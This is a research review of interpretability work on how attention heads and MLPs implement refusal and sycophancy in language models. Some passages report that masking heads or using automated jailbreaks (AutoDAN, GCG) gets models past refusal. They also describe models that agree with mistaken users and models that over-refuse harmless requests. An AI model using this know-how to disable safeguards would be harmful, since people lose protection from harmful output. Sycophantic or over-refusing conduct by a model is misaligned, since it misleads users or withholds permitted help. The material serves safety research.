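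A refusal head is one that writes along the refusal direction while the model responds to a harmful prompt. Its score is the projection of its output onto that direction, averaged over the response tokens. Repeating the selection on random subsets of the pairs gave similar lists, with an average Jaccard overlap between 0.79 and 0.97 depending on the model.

The score subtracts nothing from the write vector, so a head that writes the same thing on every prompt can still rank high. This seems to matter in Llama 2, whose refusal heads write 0.148 units of signal on easy, harmless prompts and 0.235 on harmful ones. Nearly two thirds of the signal is therefore present even when there is no harm to detect. The model's detection heads are more selective, writing 0.020 and 0.065 respectively. In the three models where Chu and colleagues tested this, even harmless requests that look harmful produced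 only about a quarter to a third of the detection signal that harmful requests did.

To test whether detection heads influence refusal heads, they swapped the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair. They then measured how much of the gap between the two runs in the refusal heads' output along r was explained by the detection heads' outputs.

| Model | Harmless output copied into the harmful run | Harmful output copied into the harmless run |
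|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

There is good evidence of a path from detection heads to refusal heads in five of the six models. The exception is Llama-3-8B, where the gap between the two runs was also much smaller to begin with. These patching results lack a random-head control, but in a related ablation, zeroing detection heads weakened the refusal heads' signal far more than zeroing random heads did.

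In every model, adding the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it, possibly because the harmful word affects the refusal heads through several routes. Activating one route would then produce much of the signal, while blocking it would leave the others working. Some of the path also runs through MLPs, since zeroing MLP neurons that write along the refusal direction weakened the refusal heads more than zeroing detection heads did.

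All of these effects were measured in what the refusal heads write, and a model could lose a third of its refusal signal and still refuse every request. A separate experiment measured the models' answers after doubling the output of the top 3% of detection heads. On prompts designed to get around refusal, the share of safe answers rose in all six models, from 40% to 79% in Mistral but only from 6% to 8% in Guanaco. As with other steering results, this doesn't show that the heads normally supply most of the signal.

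After Chu and colleagues strengthened the best combination of components in each model, five of the six also refused more of the harmless requests that look harmful. In Mistral, the refusal rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. Llama 2 was the exception, and its rate fell from 69.4% to 64.2%.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Models also decline questions they can't answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. For example, a question about a phone number might concern someone who doesn't exist or a real person whose number is private. Each of these two questions had a similar counterpart that the model should answer.

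In versions of three models trained to perform both kinds of refusal, the directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in the layer where they were closest. The training might have created this similarity, but it was slightly higher in the original models.

The analysis of heads covered only the specially trained versions. Most heads wrote very little along either direction. Those that wrote a lot tended to contribute to both kinds of refusal, though a smaller number contributed to only one. The five heads most closely aligned with the shared direction were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but were spread over earlier layers in Gemma.

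Ablating these five heads reduced the signal along the shared direction, and copying their outputs from refused prompts into prompts that the model should answer increased it. Both results are largely expected, because the heads were selected for writing along that direction. Removing such heads will usually lower the total signal, and copying in their outputs will usually raise it, unless other components compensate. The experiments support the idea that the two kinds of refusal share some heads, but only with respect to this signal.

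### Why the studies disagree

The type of intervention must explain some of the disagreement, because flattening and deletion gave very different results in the same model on the same requests. But it probably doesn't explain all of it. Replacing a head's output with its output from a prompt the model answered should distort the input to later components much as flattening does, yet when Maskey and colleagues did this, almost nothing changed.

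One likely reason is that the two experiments intervened at different tokens. Zhou and colleagues flattened a head's attention at every token, including those of the answer, while the patching experiment changed one head at only the last token of the prompt. If a head in an early layer detects a harmful word and writes the result at a nearby token, later heads can carry it to the end of the prompt. Patching the early head at the last token would then leave that result unchanged. No study has tested this explanation directly.

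The results also come from different models, the large single-head effect from Llama 2 and the patching failure from Llama 3.1. Detection heads show a similar contrast, with a 30.3% effect in Llama-2-7B and 0.7% in Llama-3-8B. Refusal may be more spread out in the newer models, perhaps because of their training, which the next section considers.

But when Chu and colleagues removed the top 1% of their detection heads, refusal heads and MLP neurons together, the share of safe answers on prompts designed to get around refusal fell from 75% to 2% in Llama-3-8B, and only from 54% to 40% in Llama-2-7B. Refusal in Llama 3 may therefore depend on a small set of heads and neurons. The experiment removed both at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

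The choice of prompts probably made a fixed set of heads harder to find in the patching study. Its 49 over-refusals came from several harmless tasks, and the direction for over-refusal changes with the task. The other studies mostly used plainly harmful requests, where a single direction works much better. The choice of prompts can't explain why none of the 10 refusals of harmful requests flipped, but with so few cases that result may be due to chance.

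Finally, the patching study measures whether the model refuses, whereas the two September 2026 studies measure the signal along the refusal direction, which can change by any amount. The September studies could therefore find consistent effects on the signal in models where the same intervention would change no answers, and the patching study could find no flipped refusals even if some heads weakened the signal considerably. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply one intervention to comparable heads in Llama 2 and Llama 3, at all token positions, and measure both the signal and the refusal rate.

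## Does training decide how concentrated a disposition is?

Refusal seemed to depend on a single head far more in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. How localized a behaviour is might therefore depend on the model's training rather than being a stable property of transformers. Training could change where the relevant heads are, how strongly the behaviour depends on them, or which components use their output.

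Training can change whether a behaviour depends on particular heads without changing what those heads write. In the invented model, heads A and B together write 3 units along d when a statement is false, and an MLP triggers a correction when the total exceeds 1 unit. If further training raised that threshold to 4, A and B would still write 3 units, but the corrections would stop. If training instead made a third head write 1.5 units along d on false statements, removing A and B would no longer stop the corrections. Probes would pick out A and B in both cases.

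### Heads inherited from a base model

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so most heads should keep doing what they did before. Zhou and colleagues report some evidence of this for refusal, where models fine-tuned from the same base had overlapping safety heads.

*The Truth Stays in the Family* examines whether models inherit the heads that detect whether an answer fits the text or image provided. It scores each head by the accuracy of a linear probe on that head's output at the end of the answer. The table shows how strongly two models' scores correlate across heads.

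| Models compared | Data for the probes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A language model and its image-and-text descendants | same source | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA descendants | different sources | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B | different sources | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Mistral may still have such heads despite the near-zero correlation. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so two separately trained models could have the same kind of head in different places. The researchers rotated Vicuna's probe directions to match Mistral's as closely as possible, then scored Mistral's heads with the rotated probes. The correlation with Mistral's own scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31, but they had fitted the rotation to Mistral's own probes, so some increase was likely anyway.

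Attention weights differed very little between Vicuna and the LLaVA models (an average distance of about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral), which probably explains most of the inheritance. The researchers add that truthful heads survive because they are in the layers that fine-tuning changes least, citing the fact that 80% of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so choosing heads at random would put about 69% there.

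To test whether inherited scores are useful, the researchers multiplied each head's output in the LLaVA models by a gate

g_h = 1 + λ · s_h

where s_h is the head's normalized score in Vicuna and λ sets the strength. They compared this with random gates on questions about which objects a photograph contains.

| Gates | LLaVA-1.5, accuracy | LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 87.7% |
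| From Vicuna's scores | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Random | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The random gates did worst, but they also changed the heads' outputs much more. They ranged from 0 to 2, while the gates based on Vicuna's scores ranged from 1 to 1.2 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 1 to 1.3 in LLaVA-NeXT. Shuffling Vicuna's gates among the heads would be a fairer control. The study therefore gives good evidence that models inherit the heads from which this kind of truthfulness can be decoded, but only weak evidence that they inherit those heads' influence on behaviour.

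The overlap between sycophancy and lying heads also seems to predate alignment. In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without post-training, Pandey found that the top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for factual lying shared 7. The tuned version shared 11 of its top 19. Both overlaps are about ten times what chance would give, so there is little sign that alignment strengthened the existing structure, although Pandey concludes that it did. Both rankings are also based only on comparing correct claims with incorrect ones, so the result doesn't show that the untuned model is sycophantic.

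### When sycophancy falls and the overlap remains

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B offer a natural experiment because, according to Pandey, they have the same base weights and differ only in post-training.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with mistaken users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top sycophancy heads shared with factual lying | 57 of 72 (0.79) | 51 of 72 (0.71) |
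| Agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 49.5% | 30.5% |

Sycophancy fell by a factor of eleven, while the shared fraction hardly changed. Pandey describes this as a circuit that persists through training. But the fraction compares two lists of heads within each model, and he doesn't report how many of the 57 shared heads in the older model are among the 51 in the newer one. Most of them probably are, since related models strongly resemble each other in other respects. Comparing the 57 heads with the 51 would be enough to check.

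The last row is more informative about what training changed. Removing the direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. So the newer model's resistance to mistaken users depends more on this signal, perhaps because training made later components respond to it more strongly. That can't be the whole difference between the models, because even without the direction the newer model agrees less often than the older one. Mean-ablating the shared heads had no clear effect in either model, so the experiment doesn't show that the newer model depends more on those heads.

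A second pair of models changed in the opposite direction. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained on preferences between answers, is 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. The rank correlation of head scores, apparently between sycophancy and factual lying, was 0.846 before this training and 0.848 after.

Pandey also ran a controlled version of the experiment. He used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to give preferred answers more probability relative to rejected ones. The 1,000 training pairs came from trivia questions. If the user was wrong, the preferred answer corrected them, and if the user was right, it agreed, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. For the sham control, he used the same prompts but chose the preferred answer at random, according to the appendix. (The main text describes the sham pairs as neutral.)

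He then trained a probe to detect mistaken users and measured how well it separated true from false statements.

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, before and after training | 28%, 2% | 52%, 28% |
| Probe AUROC before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe AUROC after anti-sycophancy training | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe AUROC after sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

All the changes in AUROC are within the 0.05 margin that Pandey set in advance. This is reasonable evidence that a model can become much less sycophantic while its signal for false statements stays about as decodable. The size of the behavioural change is less certain, because the evaluation used only 50 held-out questions. In his other experiments, Gemma's rate before any such training was 28% or 32%, not 52%.

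Training could change only W_Q and W_V, so the new behaviour must have come from changes in where heads attend or what they extract. The MLPs' weights were fixed, so their outputs could change only if their inputs did. The experiment doesn't show that the heads stayed the same, because the probe read the whole residual stream.

In Mistral, training did change how the two signals affect behaviour. Removing the sycophancy direction widened the gap between the model's responses to true and false statements by 11% before training, but narrowed it by 18% after training. Removing the lying direction reduced sycophancy by 14% before training and by 22% after it. For Gemma, Pandey gives only the effects after training.

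### Spreading refusal with dropout

If training determines how concentrated a behaviour is, developers could spread it across more heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried this for refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Qwen2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They first measured how concentrated refusal was. For each harmful prompt, they ranked heads by the size of their projection onto the refusal direction, masked the highest-ranked ones, and had another model judge the answers. Harmful answers became much more common as more heads were masked. In one example, Llama 3 refused a request about poisoning food but answered it in detail with 50 of its 1,024 heads masked. Masking around 200 heads made the text too short or incoherent to judge.

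The score doesn't account for the sign of the projection, so some of the masked heads may have been writing in the direction opposite to refusal. It also tends to be higher for heads in middle and later layers, where heads write the refusal signal, whereas the heads that ranked as important on Zhou and colleagues' score were mainly in early layers.

To spread refusal out, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model with head-level dropout, which multiplies each head's output, just before W_O, by

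m_h / (1 − β)

where m_h is 0 with probability β and 1 otherwise. At β = 0.5, a random half of the heads fall silent at each training step and the others write twice as much, which keeps the average output the same.

Suppose one head supplies the entire refusal signal, and dropout turns that head off in half of the training steps. The model fails to refuse in those steps, so training strengthens any other head that can supply the signal. Once five heads can each supply it alone, dropout turns off all five in only 1 step in 32.

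Huang and colleagues trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of ordinary ones. They applied dropout only to the harmful instructions, and weighted the loss 0.2 on those and 0.8 on the ordinary ones.

After this training, harmful answers rose much more slowly as more heads were missing. The models also resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after training for three automated attacks.

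| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-HGA | 71 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 21 |
| SI-GCG | 80 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 75 → 8 |
| Adaptive | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 4 |

MMLU scores changed by at most 1.2 points, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction.

The improvement is large, but dropout may not be the cause. The main results compare the trained models with the originals, not with models that had the same fine-tuning without dropout, so extra training on refusals could explain part of the gain. The gain could also be overstated if the attackers didn't optimize their prompts again for the trained models, since a prompt tuned to one version of a model may fail on another.

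The slower rise in harmful answers also has two possible explanations. More heads may now carry the refusal signal, as Huang and colleagues intended, or the model may have learned to rely more on MLPs, which dropout never disabled. Ablating only heads can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Refusal circuits that depend on MLPs

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared heads with MLPs directly. They used three methods to teach the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds written reasoning, before the answer, about whether the request is safe. ORPO, a preference method, trains on pairs of good and bad answers.

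They patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find the five layers with the largest effects in each trained model. Within those layers, they patched the MLPs and the five heads that attribution patching ranked highest. Components with positive effects in the table promote refusal, and those with negative effects suppress it.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
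| Llama-3.1-8B | mainly one head (−0.33) | mainly one MLP (+0.90) | spread over MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | even across heads and MLPs | mainly MLPs (−0.44 and +0.25) | even across heads and MLPs |
| Qwen3-8B | mainly MLPs | mainly MLPs (one at −0.36) | mainly MLPs (one at +0.48) |

MLPs dominate in six of the nine combinations, and a head dominates in only one. That head, in layer 30 of Llama, works against refusal after all three kinds of training, but the size of its effect depends on the training method, even with the same base model. The effect is −0.33 with SFT, −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO.

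The base model matters too, since Qwen relied on MLPs whichever method Nguyen and colleagues used. The methods differed in the amount of data as well as the training objective, since ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two used 20,000. Each combination of model and method was also apparently trained only once. None of this explains the difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because no study has compared them after the same post-training.

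The results also suggest that spreading refusal across components is not enough to make it robust. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both produced an even spread, but on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes several types of jailbreak, the model complied with 31.0% of requests after SFT and 0.0% after ORPO. Robustness must therefore also depend on something the distribution doesn't capture, such as the strength of the total refusal signal or how well the model detects disguised requests.

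A circuit that depends mainly on MLPs still needs attention heads to bring in information about a harmful word from earlier in the prompt. The largest effects were in late layers in all three models, and a search restricted to five of those layers would miss a head that detects harm in an early layer. Training could therefore shift the final decision to MLPs while the heads that detect harm stay where they were in the base model.

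The comparison also favours MLPs, because it sets a layer's entire MLP against one head at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer. If each contributed +0.03, no single head would look important, but together they would contribute +0.96, more than the strongest MLP in the table. Patching a layer's whole attention output and comparing the effect with that of patching its MLP would show whether refusal moved out of attention or only became too spread out for any one head to stand out.

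## Is the head the right unit?

The experiments so far have scored, removed or steered heads. But heads exist because engineers divided the attention layer that way, and training need not give each head a single function. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a layer's functions don't correspond one-to-one with its heads. Several heads may share one function, and one head may contribute to several.

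The name comes from a related idea about activations. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, as long as few of them are active at once. In the same way, an attention layer might perform more functions than it has heads.

### Three functions on two heads

Suppose each of two heads in one layer writes along its own single direction, and later components use the two signals to detect three kinds of request.

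| Request | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Response | Condition for the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 1 | refuse | the two signals total more than 1.5 |
| Translation | 1 | 0 | translate | signal 1 exceeds signal 2 by more than 0.5 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | write code | signal 2 exceeds signal 1 by more than 0.5 |

Two heads can serve three functions here as long as each request is of only one kind. A harmless request to translate the comments in some code would make both heads write, so the model would refuse it.

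Refusal depends on both heads, but an experimenter using patching would attribute it to only one. If the experimenter copies head outputs from a translation request into a harmful one, patching head 1 changes nothing, because it writes 1 unit on both requests, but patching head 2 stops the refusal. A probe on head 1 can't distinguish the two requests either, while a probe on head 2 always does. The experimenter would conclude that refusal is located in head 2, but a colleague who used code requests instead of translation requests would conclude that it is located in head 1.

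Zero ablation is misleading in a different way. Removing either head stops every refusal (without head 1, the model treats a harmful request as a request for code), so both get a necessity score of 1. But removing head 1 also stops all translation, so with translation as the control task, head 1's specificity is only 0.5. Refusal would look like a by-product of some general ability, even though it is a separate function with no head of its own.

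It is harder to establish that training produces such arrangements. The post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes Anthropic's first toy model, from 2023, which had to learn more word patterns than it had heads. This was meant to force superposition, but Anthropic later found that two heads could do the task without it, one copying tokens and the other suppressing copies. A commenter on the post warned that when an algorithm doesn't line up with the heads, researchers may not have understood it yet. However, in a later Anthropic toy model, two heads did implement five known functions.

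### Learning smaller units

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for the underlying functions in real models. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of thousands of very simple heads, or units. At position t, unit u computes

z_u(t) = Σ_s A_u(t,s) · v_u(s)

where A_u contains its attention weights and v_u(s) is a single number that it reads from the stream at position s. It then writes z_u(t) times one fixed direction. An ordinary head in Pythia-160M, by comparison, can write in 64 dimensions.

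In that model, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, but only the 64 with the largest z are active at each token. Training minimises the squared difference between their combined output and the real layer's output.

To measure how many of the original heads a unit is spread over, He and colleagues expressed each head's output as a combination of the units' outputs, with coefficients that give the head's share in each unit. They averaged these shares over more than a million tokens, then counted the fewest heads that together supply over 90% of a unit. For example, a unit with shares of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% counts as spread over three heads.

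According to the paper's main text, about 25% of units are spread over several heads. The appendix puts the share at about half, with a quarter of all units spread over two heads, an eighth over three and an eighth over more than three. The lower figure may count only units that need at least three heads. The shares also depend on the 90% cut-off, since a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as spread over two.

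When a unit is spread across several heads, those heads can have the same role. For example, one unit predicts "you" after a token that "you" followed earlier in the text. It comes about equally from two induction heads in layer 5.

### Features that several heads compute

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joined the short output vectors of all heads in a layer into one long vector. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild it from a few features at a time. Since each head has its own slice of the long vector, a feature's activation splits into one contribution per head. Leaving out a constant and a cut-off at zero,

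activation_i = Σ_h e_i,h · x_h

where e_i,h contains feature i's weights for head h's slice, x_h.

In a two-layer model, one feature is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation. Another feature in the same layer predicts "board" when that word followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A single induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in this second feature's activation.

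Kissane and colleagues also examined the ten autoencoder features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were clearly related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder by ablating heads in layer 10. Ablating the same head caused the most damage both to copying digits and to completing web addresses.

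The 90% figure depends on how broadly we define a job. All ten features of one head in layer 5 seem to track the context of the passage, but the annotator counted the head as having several jobs because some of the contexts were unrelated.

### What the decompositions can miss

Both methods assume that a layer's output is a sum of a few active parts, each with a fixed direction. Training favours such a solution whether or not the layer works that way, so finding units spread across heads is evidence for superposition but not proof of it. For instance, either method has to split a function that needs two dimensions. Both also treat each layer separately, so they would split a function that spans several layers. He and colleagues' units aren't fully independent, because in Pythia-160M each group of 64 shares query and key matrices.

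The reconstructions are also incomplete. In He and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, the units left about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's output with the autoencoder's version and measured how well the model predicted text. The results ranged from 75% to 99%, on a scale where 0% is the model's performance with the layer's output deleted and 100% is its performance with the output intact.

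These errors are large enough to hide a disposition. A decomposition could explain 89% of the variance in a layer's output and still completely miss a refusal signal that made up 2% of it. Both studies also trained their decompositions mostly on ordinary web text, which presumably contains few refusals by an assistant, and Kissane and colleagues suspect that autoencoders have trouble learning rare features. Neither study looked for the units behind a disposition, so the evidence that functions cross head boundaries comes from simpler behaviour.

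### Communities of heads

Researchers can also move to a larger unit, the group of heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, finds such groups from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. If an earlier component writes to the stream through a matrix W and a later one reads from it through a matrix R, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero if the reader ignores every direction that the writer uses. It is high if the writer's strongest directions are also those to which the reader responds most.

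GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between heads, because an earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Wang kept the 1,051 links whose coupling was exceptionally high for their type and the number of layers between the heads. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities with more links inside them than expected by chance. One community contains 30 heads, including all five that Wang had identified from their attention as induction heads.

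To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. The table shows how much of this gain disappeared after mean ablation in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 medium, where the community has 47 heads.

| Heads ablated | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 4.7% |
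| Rest of the community | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| Whole community | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Random heads, matched for number and layer | 1.9% | 2.0% |

In GPT-2 medium, the five heads that look most like induction heads barely matter by themselves, but the community around them is essential. The result is less clear in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, so it hardly localizes anything, and in GPT-Neo, ablating even random groups of heads removed 64% to 97% of the gain.

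Wang attributes the effect of the other community members to redundancy, but some of them may also supply the induction heads with information. In GPT-2 small, ablating the head that carries each token's identity to the next position destroyed only 1.9% of the gain, and ablating the 24 other non-induction heads in the community destroyed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 destroyed 72.9%. This would make sense if either source can supply the information the induction heads use, so that they fail only when both are ablated.

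The whole community is less specific than the five heads. Ablating it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for the induction heads alone. The weights show which heads could communicate, but not which ones do so on a given prompt. Wang tested only copying, so it is unknown whether this method would group the heads behind refusal or sycophancy.

### Four units compared

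| Unit | What it can explain about a disposition | What it hides | Contribution of MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | which component brings in the relevant information, and whether the behaviour depends on it | functions that several heads share, and the head's other jobs | left out |
| Group of heads | why the behaviour survives the loss of any one member | what each member does | left out unless the group includes neurons |
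| Direction in the residual stream | which signal later components respond to | which components wrote the signal, and from what information | included, but mixed with that of the heads |
| Learned feature | what a layer detects or writes, more precisely than a whole head | whatever the reconstruction misses | included only if researchers decompose the MLPs or the stream |

A direction can have a large effect on a behaviour without being specific to it. Wang used the weights, and in some models also activations, to pick two directions out of the hundreds or thousands in the residual stream. Deleting them destroyed 82% to 96% of the copying gain in six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. But the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by more than 8 in the Pythia models, which must have lost much more than the ability to copy. The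 refusal direction seems more selective.

MLPs matter even for copying, which depends mainly on attention. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons by how strongly their outputs couple to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1%, so the contribution is spread too thinly to be found by a search for a few important components. For refusal, the MLPs' share could be much larger, since they outweighed individual heads in most of the models Nguyen and colleagues trained.

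### The case for heads

A head is a fixed part of the architecture, so an experimenter can remove it with no reconstruction error, and two laboratories that report on head 3 in layer 20 of the same model are referring to the same component. Learned units depend on how many units the researchers allow, how many can be active at once, and what text is used for training, so a second decomposition might divide the same layer differently.

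Heads also make checkpoints easier to compare. A model has the same heads in the same places before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can repeat an ablation on both versions. An autoencoder trained on the first version may fit the second poorly, and if researchers train a new one, they must first match its features to the old ones. But a head's role can change during training, as when induction heads in the Pythia models became function-vector heads.

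Sometimes a head and a function do match closely. About half of He and colleagues' units come mainly from one head. Kissane and colleagues found features in GPT-2 small that continue a sequence such as 16, 17. These features rely heavily on a head that earlier work had identified with that function.

Features can also show that two similar heads do different jobs. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that look redundant, but the features tied to one of them mostly respond when at least two tokens in a row repeat. Kissane and colleagues tested the heads directly by changing the text so that only one token matched. That head's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43.

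Researchers could study refusal in the same way, by training an autoencoder on a chat model's responses to harmful and harmless requests, identifying the heads that contribute most to the features active before a refusal, and ablating those heads as a group. They could then ablate the MLPs that contribute to the same features, with and without the heads, to measure how much refusal depends on each.
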